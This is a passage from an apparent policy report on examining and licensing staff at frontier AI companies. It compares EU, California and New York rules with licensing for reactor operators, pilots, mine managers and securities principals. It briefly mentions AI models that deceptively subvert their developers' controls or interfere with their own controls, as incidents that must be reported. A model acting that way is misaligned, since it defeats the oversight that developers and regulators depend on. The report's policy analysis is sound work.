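Each signatory must write a safety framework and describe in it who is responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risk. A regulator designing an examination wouldn't have to decide which of a company's thousands of employees counted as AI engineers, because the company would already have said which people or teams were in charge of what. The framework must also cover a model's whole life, including its development, so the code applies to work that Article 4 probably doesn't cover.

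The chapter deals with staff mainly through a measure on "healthy risk culture". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this includes reminding employees of the company's whistleblower policy and allowing them to challenge decisions. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that leaders should promote this culture. Staff who assess risks should have enough independence and the right incentives to judge them without bias. People should use the channels for reporting concerns, and the company should respond properly.

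Kodama and Chen list several of these elements as requirements, whereas ASIS International describes them as examples of a healthy culture. If they are examples, a company could show that its culture was sound in other ways. Most of the elements concern authority and incentives, which an examination can't supply. But an engineer who is free to challenge a release decision also needs enough knowledge to recognize a wrong one, which a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy doesn't provide.

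The code sets stricter requirements for the people who test models. Signatories must normally bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" for a new model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed. They should give evaluators enough computing power, documentation and staff, and the code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires competent auditors. Lawmakers and drafters seem more willing to set standards for a frontier company's external evaluators and auditors than for the people who run it.

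### What California requires companies to tell their staff

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Its rules are stricter for "large" developers, which also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A law on examinations could use this test and avoid much of the trouble that Anderljung and colleagues had in defining a frontier company. Computing power alone becomes a worse criterion over time. The drafters of the EU code warned that the Act's lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, might cover hundreds of models within a few years. California's revenue condition would still exclude small firms if large training runs became cheap.

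SB 53 also gives special protections to California-based employees responsible for assessing or managing risk. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. The company must give them "clear notice" of their rights and responsibilities. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously and send them monthly updates on the company's investigation.

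This is a duty to inform, and it covers the law on reporting rather than the technical content of the company's safety documents. That content matters more because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. All California-based employees, not only those who manage risk, are protected if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Kodama and Chen's examples of such breaches include violations of the published framework.

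An engineer can report such a breach only if she recognises it. Suppose the framework requires a certain test before a model goes into wide internal use, and her team skips it. If she has never read the framework, she may think the team was just busy, but if she knows it well, she has evidence of a possible breach and legal protection for reporting it. An examination could therefore help even at a company whose managers don't want to listen, because some of the people who passed it could report breaches to the state.

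SB 53 would also allow a company to make an examination binding on itself. If Anthropic wrote into its framework that nobody may approve a risk report without passing a test, it would have to follow that rule or risk a penalty. Companies have little reason to do this, since a company without such a rule can't be penalized for breaking it. A $1 million fine is also only about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading companies. A company could later drop the rule by revising its framework, although signatories of the EU code have to log how and why they change theirs.

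METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws on the EU code and SB 53. Its part on risk responsibility has headings for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. An examination clause would fit under any of the three.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than California's law and allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows fifteen days. Otherwise the two laws are quite similar, according to Kodama and Chen.

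### A guide for people who won't read the statutes

Few engineers will read three sets of rules in the original, but Kodama and Chen's January 2026 guide for staff at frontier companies is short enough to read over lunch. It explains what California and the EU code each require, one subject at a time, such as incident reports, security or whistleblowing. The main text is in plain English, with much of the legal wording in footnotes and the reporting deadlines in tables. The guide also explains how to contact the European AI Office and suggests talking to a lawyer before making a disclosure.

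The deadlines show why someone might want such a guide. Suppose an engineer discovers that an outsider has copied a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run it. The EU code gives her company five days to report a serious security breach like this. California's fifteen-day deadline for unauthorised access to weights applies only if the access leads to death or injury. If nobody has been hurt, the company may have to report the theft in Europe but not in California. If the theft creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, however, California allows only 24 hours.

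Some of the distinctions are easy to get wrong. Developers must tell California if a model deceptively subverts their controls, but not if it behaves deceptively in an evaluation designed to bring out deception. An engineer who confuses the two might report a routine test or, worse, dismiss a real incident as an artefact of testing. A short written scenario could check whether she can tell them apart.

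The guide would need work to serve as a syllabus. It covers the RAISE Act in a single paragraph and leaves out Article 4. It also can't cover each company's own thresholds and procedures, which California makes binding on large developers. METR is an outside organisation with no power over the companies' staff, so the guide can make the rules easier to understand only for those who choose to read it.

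Kodama and Chen mention no duty to train or test staff in their account of SB 53 and the EU code. Their guide is meant to tell employees what the rules mean for them, so they would probably have mentioned a compulsory examination if there were one.

### Voluntary standards and the case for waiting

Two general standards go a little further than the laws on competence, but both are voluntary. One is the framework for managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, the NIST framework calls only for personnel to receive risk training relevant to their duties. That is closer to what a frontier company needs than general AI literacy, since people who test for dangerous capabilities need to know what the results mean. The company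 still decides what the training covers and whether and how to check it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, emphasises competence, documentation and continual improvement. A company can show that it takes competence seriously by keeping records of it. Outside auditors can certify a company's management system against the standard, but the certificate applies to the organisation and not to individual employees.

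The think tank Interface recommends building on texts like these by sorting employees into three levels. Everyone would learn the basics, and the company would record that they had. People who need AI systems for their work would also be trained on those specific systems. At the highest level, employers would assess the competence of people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, document the result, and review it at least once a year or whenever the system changed. This recommended review is the closest thing to requalification in any of these texts.

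The levels depend on what a person does with AI rather than on job title or seniority. That is sensible for a bank or a hospital, but at a frontier company it would assign some people to the wrong level. An executive who approves a risk report doesn't operate or oversee a "high-risk" system in the Act's sense, so she might need only the basic awareness course, even though her decision could affect far more people than a recruiter's. The scheme would need another category for people who decide whether a model is safe enough to develop or release.

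Interface advises against introducing AI literacy certificates yet, because it worries that they would become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses. It cites a 2024 review which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were built for students or the general public, and that few had undergone more than basic validity checks. The advice is sound for a certificate meant for the whole workforce, but it applies less to an examination on one company's safety framework, where the examiner can check many answers against a written text. The harder questions, about judgement, would still need the kind of research that Interface wants.

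### What companies disclose about their own practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, surveyed companies including OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI about their internal practices. Its questions on internal deployment, meaning the use of new models by a company's own staff, cover safety testing, logging, monitoring and access, but not whether staff need any training before they use the models.

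One safeguard on the survey's list comes close to a competence rule. A company can restrict access to "helpful-only" models, which lack most of the usual guardrails, and grant it for a limited time to staff who apply with a legitimate research need. One of the three companies reported doing this. Such a company already decides who may use these models person by person, but it judges need rather than competence. It could add a short test to the application form without any new law. An engineer who failed would lose access to a tool until she tried again, a much milder penalty than losing her job.

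Another of the three reported no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, so an examiner would have had nothing to ask its staff about on that subject. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework and said it had no models at the Critical level, an answer it gave before its Astra announcement in August 2026.

These are the companies' own accounts, and a survey can't show whether staff follow the rules or know them.

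The table separates what the current rules require companies to do for their staff from what an examination or a licence would add.

| Duty | AI laws in the EU, California and New York | Codes and voluntary standards |
|---|---|---|
| Inform staff | California: notice of whistleblower rights and responsibilities to employees who assess or manage risk | EU code: yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy |
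| Train staff | EU: measures to support AI literacy; from December 2027, enough training for people who oversee certain high-risk systems | NIST: risk training relevant to duties. ISO/IEC 42001: attention to competence, with records |
| Test staff | None | None |
| Employ only licensed staff | None | None |

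## How reactor operators, pilots and high-containment laboratory staff are examined

No law yet requires frontier AI companies to test their staff. But nobody in the United States can run a nuclear reactor or fly an airliner without passing several tests, and operators and pilots must retake some of them regularly. Biologists who handle dangerous pathogens need training, and for some pathogens they also need government approval, but their laboratory usually decides whether to examine them.

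### How a reactor operator gets a licence

*Operators' Licenses*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires anyone who works the controls of a US reactor to hold a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and anyone who directs those people to hold a senior operator's licence. A trainee can work the controls without a licence if a licensed operator is there to direct her. The engineers who designed the reactor and the executives of the company that runs it don't need a licence under this requirement unless they direct operators themselves.

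A candidate's employer has to request the examination, certify that she has completed its own training, and show that it needs her as an operator. She must also have carried out at least five significant manoeuvres that affect the reactor's power or reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away), at the plant or on a simulator of its control room. A doctor has to examine her at the start and every two years afterwards.

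The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* gives operators six hours for the written examination and sets a pass mark of 80%. A new candidate for senior operator answers 25 further questions at that level, and must get at least 18 of them right (70%) as well as scoring 80% overall.

The questions for operators come from fourteen subjects, which range from the physics of fission to the plant's emergency procedures. Senior operators have seven more, including the conditions in the plant's licence, the operating limits in its technical specifications and the reasons for them, and the procedures for getting authority to change the plant's design or operation. Question writers also draw on the plant's safety analysis and its reports of past events. These documents closely resemble a frontier AI company's safety framework, safety cases and incident reports. Senior operators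 are therefore tested on safety documents, but only as part of a larger examination on how to do their job.

One of the operating test's two parts is a walk-through, in which an examiner describes the state of the plant and gives the candidate a task. A new candidate does fifteen of these tasks, mostly in the control room or simulator, with the rest in the plant. In some, the usual method won't work, and she has to follow an alternative in the plant's procedures. She may look things up, as operators normally do, but she has to know certain settings and the immediate steps in an emergency from memory.

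She works in the simulator as part of a crew, through two or three scenarios each lasting an hour to an hour and a half. An instructor plays everyone outside the control room, from the maintenance supervisors to the plant's management. If she notices a colleague's mistake and lets it pass, the examiner may conclude that she agreed with it. A mistake she starts to make still counts against her if a colleague corrects it. The exercise can show whether someone will contradict a colleague, at least while an examiner is watching, which a written test can't do.

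A candidate for a reactor operator's license must pass every part of the exam. She must wait two months to reapply after a first failure, six months after a second, and two years after any later one. Each time, her employer must describe the extra training she has had.

A company that runs a reactor may write the operator licensing examination and mark the written part, but the NRC has to approve the questions first, and its examiners conduct the operating test. The agency tried letting companies write the questions in a voluntary pilot program from October 1995 to April 1996. Travers (1998), in *Final Rule -- Requirements for Initial Operator Licensing Examinations*, then asked the Commission to allow the practice without making it compulsory. Company staff who know what is in an examination have to sign a security agreement and may not teach the candidates who are about to take it.

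### Keeping the licence

The licence lasts six years and is valid at one plant. The operator follows a requalification programme that runs in cycles of no more than two years and includes a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. She practises for a long list of events, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, some of them every year. She must also keep up with changes to the plant's design, procedures and licence. If she works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter, she must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to her duties.

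The NRC can suspend or revoke a reactor operator's licence if she breaks the agency's rules, makes a false statement in her application, or behaves in a way it considers a hazard to safe operation. According to the eCFR, the licence also expires if she leaves her job or her employer decides she no longer needs it.

A reactor operator's licence gives the public some assurance that she is competent, but it gives her little protection from her boss because she can't take it to another employer. Sharma's plan for AI engineers relies on a licence that they can take with them.

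These rules may change soon. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and in March 2026 the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed June as the publication date for a proposal affecting operators' licences. The examination requirements were still in force in mid-July.

### How the NRC decides what to ask

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. The operators had passed the licensing examinations of the time, but those hadn't prepared them for what they saw.

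The action plan that followed called for better standards for training simulators and a review of existing ones. The NRC's *Task HF3* describes how the agency then rebuilt the examination. The agency wanted questions that measured whether someone could do the job safely, and it wanted different examiners to test people in the same way. It had a working bank of questions by December 1984. In 1987, eight years after the accident, it published new licensing rules (March), a supplement to its catalogue of what operators need to know (April), and a revised handbook for examiners (May).

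The NRC began the catalogue with studies of the operator's job. Analysts list an operator's duties, break each one into tasks, and ask what she has to know and be able to do to perform them. For example, one duty might be to respond to a loss of feedwater, the water that the reactor's heat turns into steam. She has to recognise the alarm, check whether the backup pumps have started, and start them herself if they haven't. To do that, she needs to know what the alarm means and which pumps should start automatically. The catalogue would list these as separate items, and examiners would write questions on a sample of items from across the whole catalogue.

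Pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors, the two kinds in commercial use in the United States, have separate catalogues. *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators* (Tindell and Cushing, 2020) covers pressurised-water reactors. The boiling-water edition covers plant systems, emergencies, components and theory, and the NRC gave many of its items new importance ratings in the latest revision. Each plant also analyses its own operators' duties, bases its training objectives on that analysis, and revises the training according to how well trainees later perform at work.

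NRC (2020) says the catalogues are the basis for "content-valid" examinations, meaning that the questions match the job. This match doesn't show that people who score well run reactors more safely. Showing that would require comparing scores with later performance on the job, and in the 1980s the NRC planned to find out whether it could measure performance well enough to make the comparison. Some failures also have little to do with knowledge. In the month the new licensing rules appeared, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant, where licensed operators had been sleeping on duty.

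### Reactors that don't depend on their operators

The catalogues don't fit every new reactor. Designers now propose plants with different coolants, smaller crews and more automation, so the NRC decided to let companies base each plant's examination on the task analysis from its design. NRC reviewers check that a company's list of required knowledge covers every aspect of the job, including the fundamentals of how the plant works.

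Optional rules for new reactors took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Some designs can meet the safety criteria without anyone having to act in an accident. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that under the rules, "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones at these plants.

Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the company sets and marks the operators' tests, but the NRC must approve the programme beforehand and may send someone to watch. If an operator fails requalification, the company must take her off the job until she has retrained and passed.

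A frontier company could adopt this arrangement fairly easily. It would write an examination on its own framework, a regulator would approve the examination, and the company would have to remove from the role anyone who failed. But the NRC offers this lighter system only where safety doesn't depend on what operators do in an accident. A frontier company's safeguards depend on people noticing that a model has reached a threshold and deciding what to do about it, which is an argument for the stricter system.

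### Airline pilots

To fly for a US airline, a pilot needs an airline transport pilot certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). She takes an approved course that includes simulator training, then a multiple-choice test on subjects such as weather, navigation, aerodynamics and the regulations.

The pilot then takes a practical test. An FAA inspector, or an examiner authorised by the FAA, questions her and then watches her fly in an aircraft or an approved simulator. She has to deal with emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. The FAA publishes the standards in advance, so she and the examiner both know how far she may stray from the correct height or speed. To command a large aircraft, she needs a qualification for that type, which has its own practical test.

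Airline captains keep taking tests throughout their careers. On the standard schedule, a captain has a proficiency check every year, usually in a simulator, and either another check or more simulator training about six months later. The examiner may well be an FAA-approved colleague at the same airline. A captain who fails can't fly passengers until she has retrained and passed. Few pilots ever lose an engine during take-off with passengers on board, so they keep in practice for it in the simulator.

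A pilot's certificate has no expiry date, and she can take it to another airline. This makes it closer than a reactor operator's licence to the one Sharma wants. The FAA can order a pilot to retake a test if it doubts her competence, and it can suspend or revoke her certificate, though she can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board.

### High-containment laboratories

There are four biosafety levels for laboratories that work with pathogens. Level 3 is for pathogens that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, and level 4 is for the most dangerous ones, which often have no vaccine or treatment. Under the standard US manual, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, supervisors should make sure that staff are proficient before they start work at these levels. The manual doesn't set a national examination.

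The law is stricter for "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. Before someone can have access to them, the FBI checks her background and the government has to approve her by name, and it can later withdraw its approval. Her laboratory must train her, repeat the training every year, and record how it checked that she had understood. The laboratory chooses how to check this, and could give her an examination, watch her work or ask her questions.

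Some laboratories set an examination, but in one account staff who had passed it still neglected safety. In an online discussion of safety at AI companies, a commenter described a laboratory where the commenter's wife had worked with Covid and other viruses. Everyone had to complete about a month of safety training and pass an examination before entering. The staff had master's degrees or doctorates and knew that the viruses were dangerous. Even so, they put off replacing ultraviolet lamps and responding to suit alerts for new filters or batteries, and they often stayed all night without proper sleep to finish an experiment. There was also a rumour that someone had taken a mobile phone inside.

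This anecdote is second-hand, and some of its details are odd. The commenter calls the laboratory level 3 but describes positive-pressure suits, which are more typical of level 4. Still, the commenter's explanation that people relaxed because nothing bad had happened so far is believable. Biologists also complain that some rules are stricter than the danger warrants, such as washing contaminated hands for fifteen minutes, and people who think a rule exists to protect the institution are likely to ignore it. They could answer an examination question about the rule correctly and still ignore it.

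### How far frontier AI work resembles these jobs

The table compares the three occupations with work at a frontier company.

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots | High-containment staff | Frontier AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there agreed knowledge? | Yes, in national catalogues | Yes, in national test standards | Partly, with much left to each laboratory | Little beyond each company's own documents |
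| How fast does it change? | Over years | Over years, with a new test for each aircraft type | Slowly for basic practice | Within months |
| Can trainers simulate an emergency? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with drills for spills and injuries | Partly |
| Can one person's error cause the harm? | Yes, despite automatic protection | Yes, despite a second pilot | Yes, by infecting herself and then others | Sometimes |
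| Can an outside body withdraw permission? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for select agents | No |

The lack of agreed knowledge looks like the most serious difference. Task analysis partly addresses this because it starts from a role rather than a whole profession. An analyst could list what someone must do before approving a risk report, such as checking which thresholds apply and whether the tests could have missed a dangerous capability. The analyst could then work out what that person needs to know. The NRC already accepts this method for reactors that nobody has operated commercially.

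Deciding what counts as a wrong answer is harder. One NRC example is an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An examiner can't mark that fairly, because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have followed it. The task also needs a lower limit, and an operator who hasn't started the pump before the pressure reaches it fails. Engineers can calculate that limit for a reactor. For Anthropic's research threshold, an examiner would have to decide how long an employee could watch the evidence build up before staying silent was a mistake. People who disagree about the risks would choose different limits.

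Rapid change is especially a problem for a national syllabus. The NRC published drafts of its two main catalogues for comment in April 2017, received eight comments, and issued the final versions in September 2020. A regulator working at that pace would test Anthropic's staff on rules the company had already replaced. But nuclear operators are kept informed about changes at their own plant through requalification, not through the catalogues. The NRC has also merged its separate examination on general principles into the examination for each plant. An AI regulator could likewise approve the method and leave each company to update the questions.

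Simulators work for reactors because engineers know how the plant should behave. The company running the plant has to test its simulator against the plant's actual or predicted performance and correct any discrepancy. Software is easier to copy than a reactor, so a frontier AI company could rehearse a good deal with a real model and its real reporting channels. An examiner could give a candidate test results like those that led OpenAI to stop some of its work on Astra, and see whom she called and what she halted. But the most worrying emergencies involve models that don't exist yet, so nobody can check a simulation of them against the real thing. Staff could then face a situation that their training hadn't covered, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

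The analogy is weakest on how much one person can do alone. A reactor operator or pilot may have only minutes to act, and a mistake can do damage before anyone else notices it. The people who write and approve a risk report at Anthropic have time to look up the policy, and a colleague would probably catch a simple misunderstanding. The analogy holds better for someone who discovers that an outsider has stolen a model's weights, or that a model is interfering with its own controls. That person may have to act quickly and needs to know whom to call without reading sixty pages first.

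The NRC examines the people who run finished plants, and the FAA examines the people who fly finished aircraft, but neither examination is for the engineers who design the plants or aircraft. At a frontier company, the same people may invent a model, test it and use it in their own research, often before they know what it can do. Their closest counterparts are the scientists in a high-containment laboratory, who are also highly educated researchers doing new experiments with something dangerous. This comparison is the least encouraging for supporters of an examination requirement, because the government relies on background checks, equipment and supervision for these scientists and leaves the testing of their knowledge to the laboratory.

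If a legislature licensed AI engineers, a ban on one of them would be harder to enforce than a ban on a reactor operator. The NRC can enforce its bans partly because it also licenses the plants, and a company that let an unlicensed person run a reactor would risk its own licence. No US company needs a licence to train a frontier model, so a regulator that barred an engineer would have to rely on fines or the company's cooperation to keep her away from the models.

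## Examinations and personal duties for executives in other industries

Most industries don't test their top executives. The executives of a nuclear power company don't need an operator's licence, and an airline's chief executive doesn't have to know how to fly. But coal mines, hazardous businesses in China, US securities firms and the US Navy's nuclear-powered ships all have examinations for people in charge. British financial regulators approve senior managers without an examination, then hold each of them responsible for a defined part of the business.

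### Mine managers

Britain's Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1872 required all but the smallest coal mines to have a manager with a certificate of competency. In each mining district, a board of mine owners, mine workers, mining engineers and a government inspector examined candidates on what they needed to know to work the mines there. People who already managed mines could get a certificate for their experience instead. If a certified manager seemed incompetent or grossly negligent, the Home Secretary could order an inquiry, which could end with the loss of the certificate.

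Mine managers had to pass an examination, but the owners they worked for did not. In the Coal Mines Act of 1911, Parliament barred owners from the technical management of a mine unless they were qualified to be managers themselves. A similar rule at a frontier company would stop a chief executive who had not passed the examination from overruling a qualified subordinate on questions such as whether a model had been tested adequately.

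Managers who held certificates could still break the law. In October 1913 an explosion at the Senghenydd colliery in Wales killed 439 miners. The mine had missed a deadline for installing fans that could reverse the flow of air, and a court fined the manager £24 for breaches of the 1911 Act. He almost certainly knew about the fan rule, because inspectors had already given the mine extra time to comply.

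Queensland, a coal-mining state in Australia, has a modern version of the system. Every coal mine there needs a site senior executive, who is the most senior person at or near the mine with responsibility for it. She must pass an examination on the state's mining safety law. An underground mine also needs a manager with a first-class certificate of competency, for which the state's Board of Examiners sets written and oral examinations. A company can't appoint someone who hasn't qualified, and the state can suspend or cancel a qualification if the holder neglects her safety duties.

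Queensland law requires the person who runs a mine to pass an examination, but not the company directors who set her budget. The directors must exercise due diligence over safety and can be held personally liable if they don't. This distinction is harder to make at a frontier AI company, where the chief executive may personally approve the risk report for a model.

### Heads of hazardous businesses in China

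China's Work Safety Law requires the "principal person in charge" of certain businesses, along with their safety managers, to pass a government assessment of safety knowledge and management ability. The requirement covers mining, metal smelting, construction, transport, and businesses that make, sell, store or handle dangerous substances. In a coal company, the rules on safety training count the chair, the general manager and the directors of individual mines as principal persons in charge.

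The heads of coal companies must pass a safety exam within six months of their appointment. The exam covers safety law, the main hazards of their industry, accident prevention and emergency response. If the head of a hazardous business hasn't passed, the authorities can order the company to put this right and fine it up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). If it misses the deadline, they can suspend its operations and fine the managers responsible.

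The same law punishes the principal person in charge if an accident happens because she neglected her duties. Her fine rises with the severity of the accident, from 40% to 100% of her previous year's income. She can also lose her post and be banned from running any business for five years. After the worst accidents, she can be banned for life from heading a business in the same industry. An executive who has passed the assessment would struggle to argue that she didn't know what the law required.

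Far fewer people die in Chinese coal mines now than in the early 2000s, but that doesn't show that examining executives works. Over the same period, the government closed thousands of small mines, and the remaining mines got better equipment.

### Supervising principals at US securities firms

The most detailed scheme for executives comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anyone who manages a firm's securities business is a "principal" and must register with FINRA. The definition in FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* expressly includes the chief executive, the chief financial officer and voting members of the firm's executive committee.

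The rule applies to the brokerage firm itself. If a bank owns the brokerage, the rule doesn't cover the bank's chief executive unless she is actively engaged in managing the brokerage's securities business. Lawmakers who copied the rule for AI would have to decide whether it covered only the company that trained the models or also a parent such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

Different principals take different examinations. A chief financial officer responsible for the firm's financial filings takes one on finance and operations. The general examination is the Series 24, and candidates also have to pass a basic examination on the industry and another on a particular line of work, such as selling securities or investment banking. FINRA's *Series 24* explains that this last examination determines what the new principal may supervise. For example, someone who has qualified in investment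 banking becomes an investment banking principal.

FINRA also requires a principal who approves the content of research reports on shares to register for that purpose, which normally means passing examinations in both research and supervision. Following this precedent, a regulator could require whoever approves a frontier company's risk report to pass an examination, without deciding who else in the company counts as an executive or an engineer.

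The Series 24 has 150 scored multiple-choice questions, and candidates must answer 105 (70%) correctly in three hours and 45 minutes. They can't bring reference material. FINRA's *General Securities Principal Qualification Examination (Series 24) Content Outline* (2023) divides the questions among five parts of a principal's job. The largest part has 45 questions on the general supervision of the firm, including how to write its supervisory procedures, keep them up to date and test whether they work. There are 32 questions each on trading, on customers, and on investment banking and research, and nine on registering the firm and its staff.

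FINRA chose these topics after studying what principals do at many kinds of firms, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for reactor operators. A committee from the industry writes the questions, and each question has to match an item in the outline. The committee and FINRA's staff update the questions when the rules change, and candidates have to keep up with the rule changes.

The Series 24 tests rules that apply to the whole industry. A candidate has to know that her firm needs written procedures for supervising its brokers, but she isn't tested on what those procedures say. An examination on a frontier company's safety framework would test what the company's own document says. The Series 24 is therefore a better model for writing and running such an examination than for choosing its content.

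### Failing the Series 24

Someone who fails can't register as a principal, but she can retake the exam after 30 days, or after 180 days if it was her third failure within two years. According to FINRA's *Notices*, these periods will fall to 15 and 60 days on 19 January 2027.

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026) gives FINRA's reasons for the waits, which date from 1989. FINRA wanted people to study the job instead of memorising the questions they had just seen. It also wanted to stop them passing questions to others and to have time to investigate cheating. It now thinks shorter waits are safe for its most popular examinations, because it has thousands of questions and gives each candidate only a few. An examination on one company's safety framework would have far fewer possible questions and perhaps a few hundred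 candidates who all work together, so the original reasons for long waits would apply more strongly.

More than 70% of candidates pass the Series 24 at the first attempt, and 78% of those who fail take it again. More than half of those who retake it wait over 60 days, although they could retake it after 30. These figures suggest that the examination is a serious obstacle for some candidates but rarely a permanent one. They don't show whether the people who pass supervise their firms any better. The best evidence on behaviour comes from a different securities examination. Economists used a change in its content to look for an effect on advisers' misconduct.

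FINRA's *1210. Registration Requirements* also lets some people work as principals before they qualify. A firm can give an experienced broker the role for 120 days while she takes the examination. If she fails on the first day, the present waits let her try again on days 31 and 61, but a third failure would rule her out until day 241, after the 120 days end. The shorter waits would allow a fourth attempt on day 91. Either way, the firm would have an unqualified supervisor for months. A frontier company might train and release a new model in that time.

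FINRA can also waive the examination in exceptional cases, and it may accept experience in a related field as a good enough reason. AI companies would probably ask for the same flexibility when hiring a well-known scientist or a chief executive from another industry. FINRA at least makes the decision itself, so a firm can't exempt its own executives from the examination.

Principals who stay in the industry must complete continuing education but don't normally retake the examination. They must pass it again if they leave for two years or more without keeping up their qualification, or if FINRA revokes their registration. These rules may be enough for securities law, but they wouldn't suit safety frameworks that change several times a year.

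### Captains of nuclear-powered ships

The US Navy expects the captains of its nuclear-powered ships to understand the ships' reactors. Most submarine officers train on reactors at the start of their careers and later pass an examination that qualifies them to run a ship's engineering department. Before an officer takes command, she spends about three months at the headquarters of Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Its engineers teach her about the reactor's design and operation, and they examine her. If she doesn't pass, the Navy won't give her command of a nuclear-powered ship.

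Commanders of aircraft carriers are a closer parallel to executives who come from outside the field. US law reserves command of carriers for naval aviators and flight officers, who usually know nothing about reactors until late in their careers. They must then study reactors for more than a year, partly alongside much younger officers, despite their seniority and success in another specialism.

Testing continues after the captain takes command. Examiners from outside the ship regularly come aboard, question the crew and watch how it handles simulated reactor faults. A bad result affects the careers of both the captain and the people who made the mistakes.

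The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident. But Naval Reactors also controls how the reactors are designed, built and maintained, and selects the officers who run them, so nobody can tell how much the captains' training contributes to that record. Its director serves for eight years, much longer than most admirals stay in one post, and can insist on safety when operational commanders are in a hurry. A frontier company could copy the three-month course more easily than create an office that independent of its chief executive.

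### How Britain holds senior managers responsible

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that the leaders of British banks had often escaped blame because nobody could establish who was responsible for what. In response, Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

A firm must get approval from a regulator before someone takes a senior role, such as chief executive, head of risk or, in larger firms, head of operations and technology. The regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority, which deals with how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which deals with the soundness of banks and insurers. They consider the candidate's honesty, finances, experience and competence and interview some candidates, but there is no standard examination.

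With the application, the firm submits a statement of the candidate's responsibilities. If the firm later breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her personally, but only if it proves that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament had originally wanted the manager to prove that she did take reasonable steps, but it dropped that requirement in 2016, before it took effect.

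The "certification" in the regime's name applies to people who rank below the senior managers but could still seriously harm the firm or its customers. Their employer has to certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. An employer can use an examination as part of this check, but the regime doesn't generally require one. Almost all other staff have to follow basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence.

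Under such a regime, a frontier AI company's chief executive might sign a statement accepting responsibility for deciding whether a model had reached a capability threshold. If she missed one, a regulator would ask who had checked the test results, whether she had heard from the researchers who disagreed, and what she had done about their objections. She could have good answers to these questions even though her decision was wrong.

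### Two bankers

In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising someone he had recruited. The bank's own investigation concluded that he had honestly but mistakenly believed he was allowed to do this. This suggests that an executive can misunderstand an important rule, and that an examination question on how to treat whistleblowers might have corrected him before he acted.

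Carlos Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, another British bank, when it moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The move locked many of them out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him about £82,000 because he had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. Abarca could have passed a test on the rules for managing suppliers and still made this mistake, so the important rule was the one that made him personally responsible for checking.

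An examination can find a misunderstanding like Staley's before it harms anyone, and it holds everyone to the same minimum standard, but it needs agreed answers. A personal duty can cover decisions such as Abarca's, where the right course depends on the circumstances, so an examiner couldn't write the answer in advance. This is useful in frontier AI because experts disagree about so much. A personal duty also gives executives more to lose if they act badly, which an examination can't do by itself.

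Enforcing a personal duty requires a regulator with the time and skill to reconstruct an executive's decision. British regulators fined Abarca five years after the failure, and they have fined very few senior managers for breaching their duties. If a model caused a catastrophe, a fine five years later would be of little use, so the duty can only prevent harm if executives fear the penalty enough to be careful beforehand. They may respond by keeping better records of their decisions without making better decisions.

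FINRA examines the principals of US securities firms and requires each firm's chief executive to certify every year that the firm has processes for complying with the rules and for testing whether those processes work. The chief executive therefore has good reason to read them before signing. A frontier AI company's chief executive could sign a similar statement about the company's safety framework, and a short examination would give other people some reason to believe that she understood what she had signed.

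### Official reviews of the British regime

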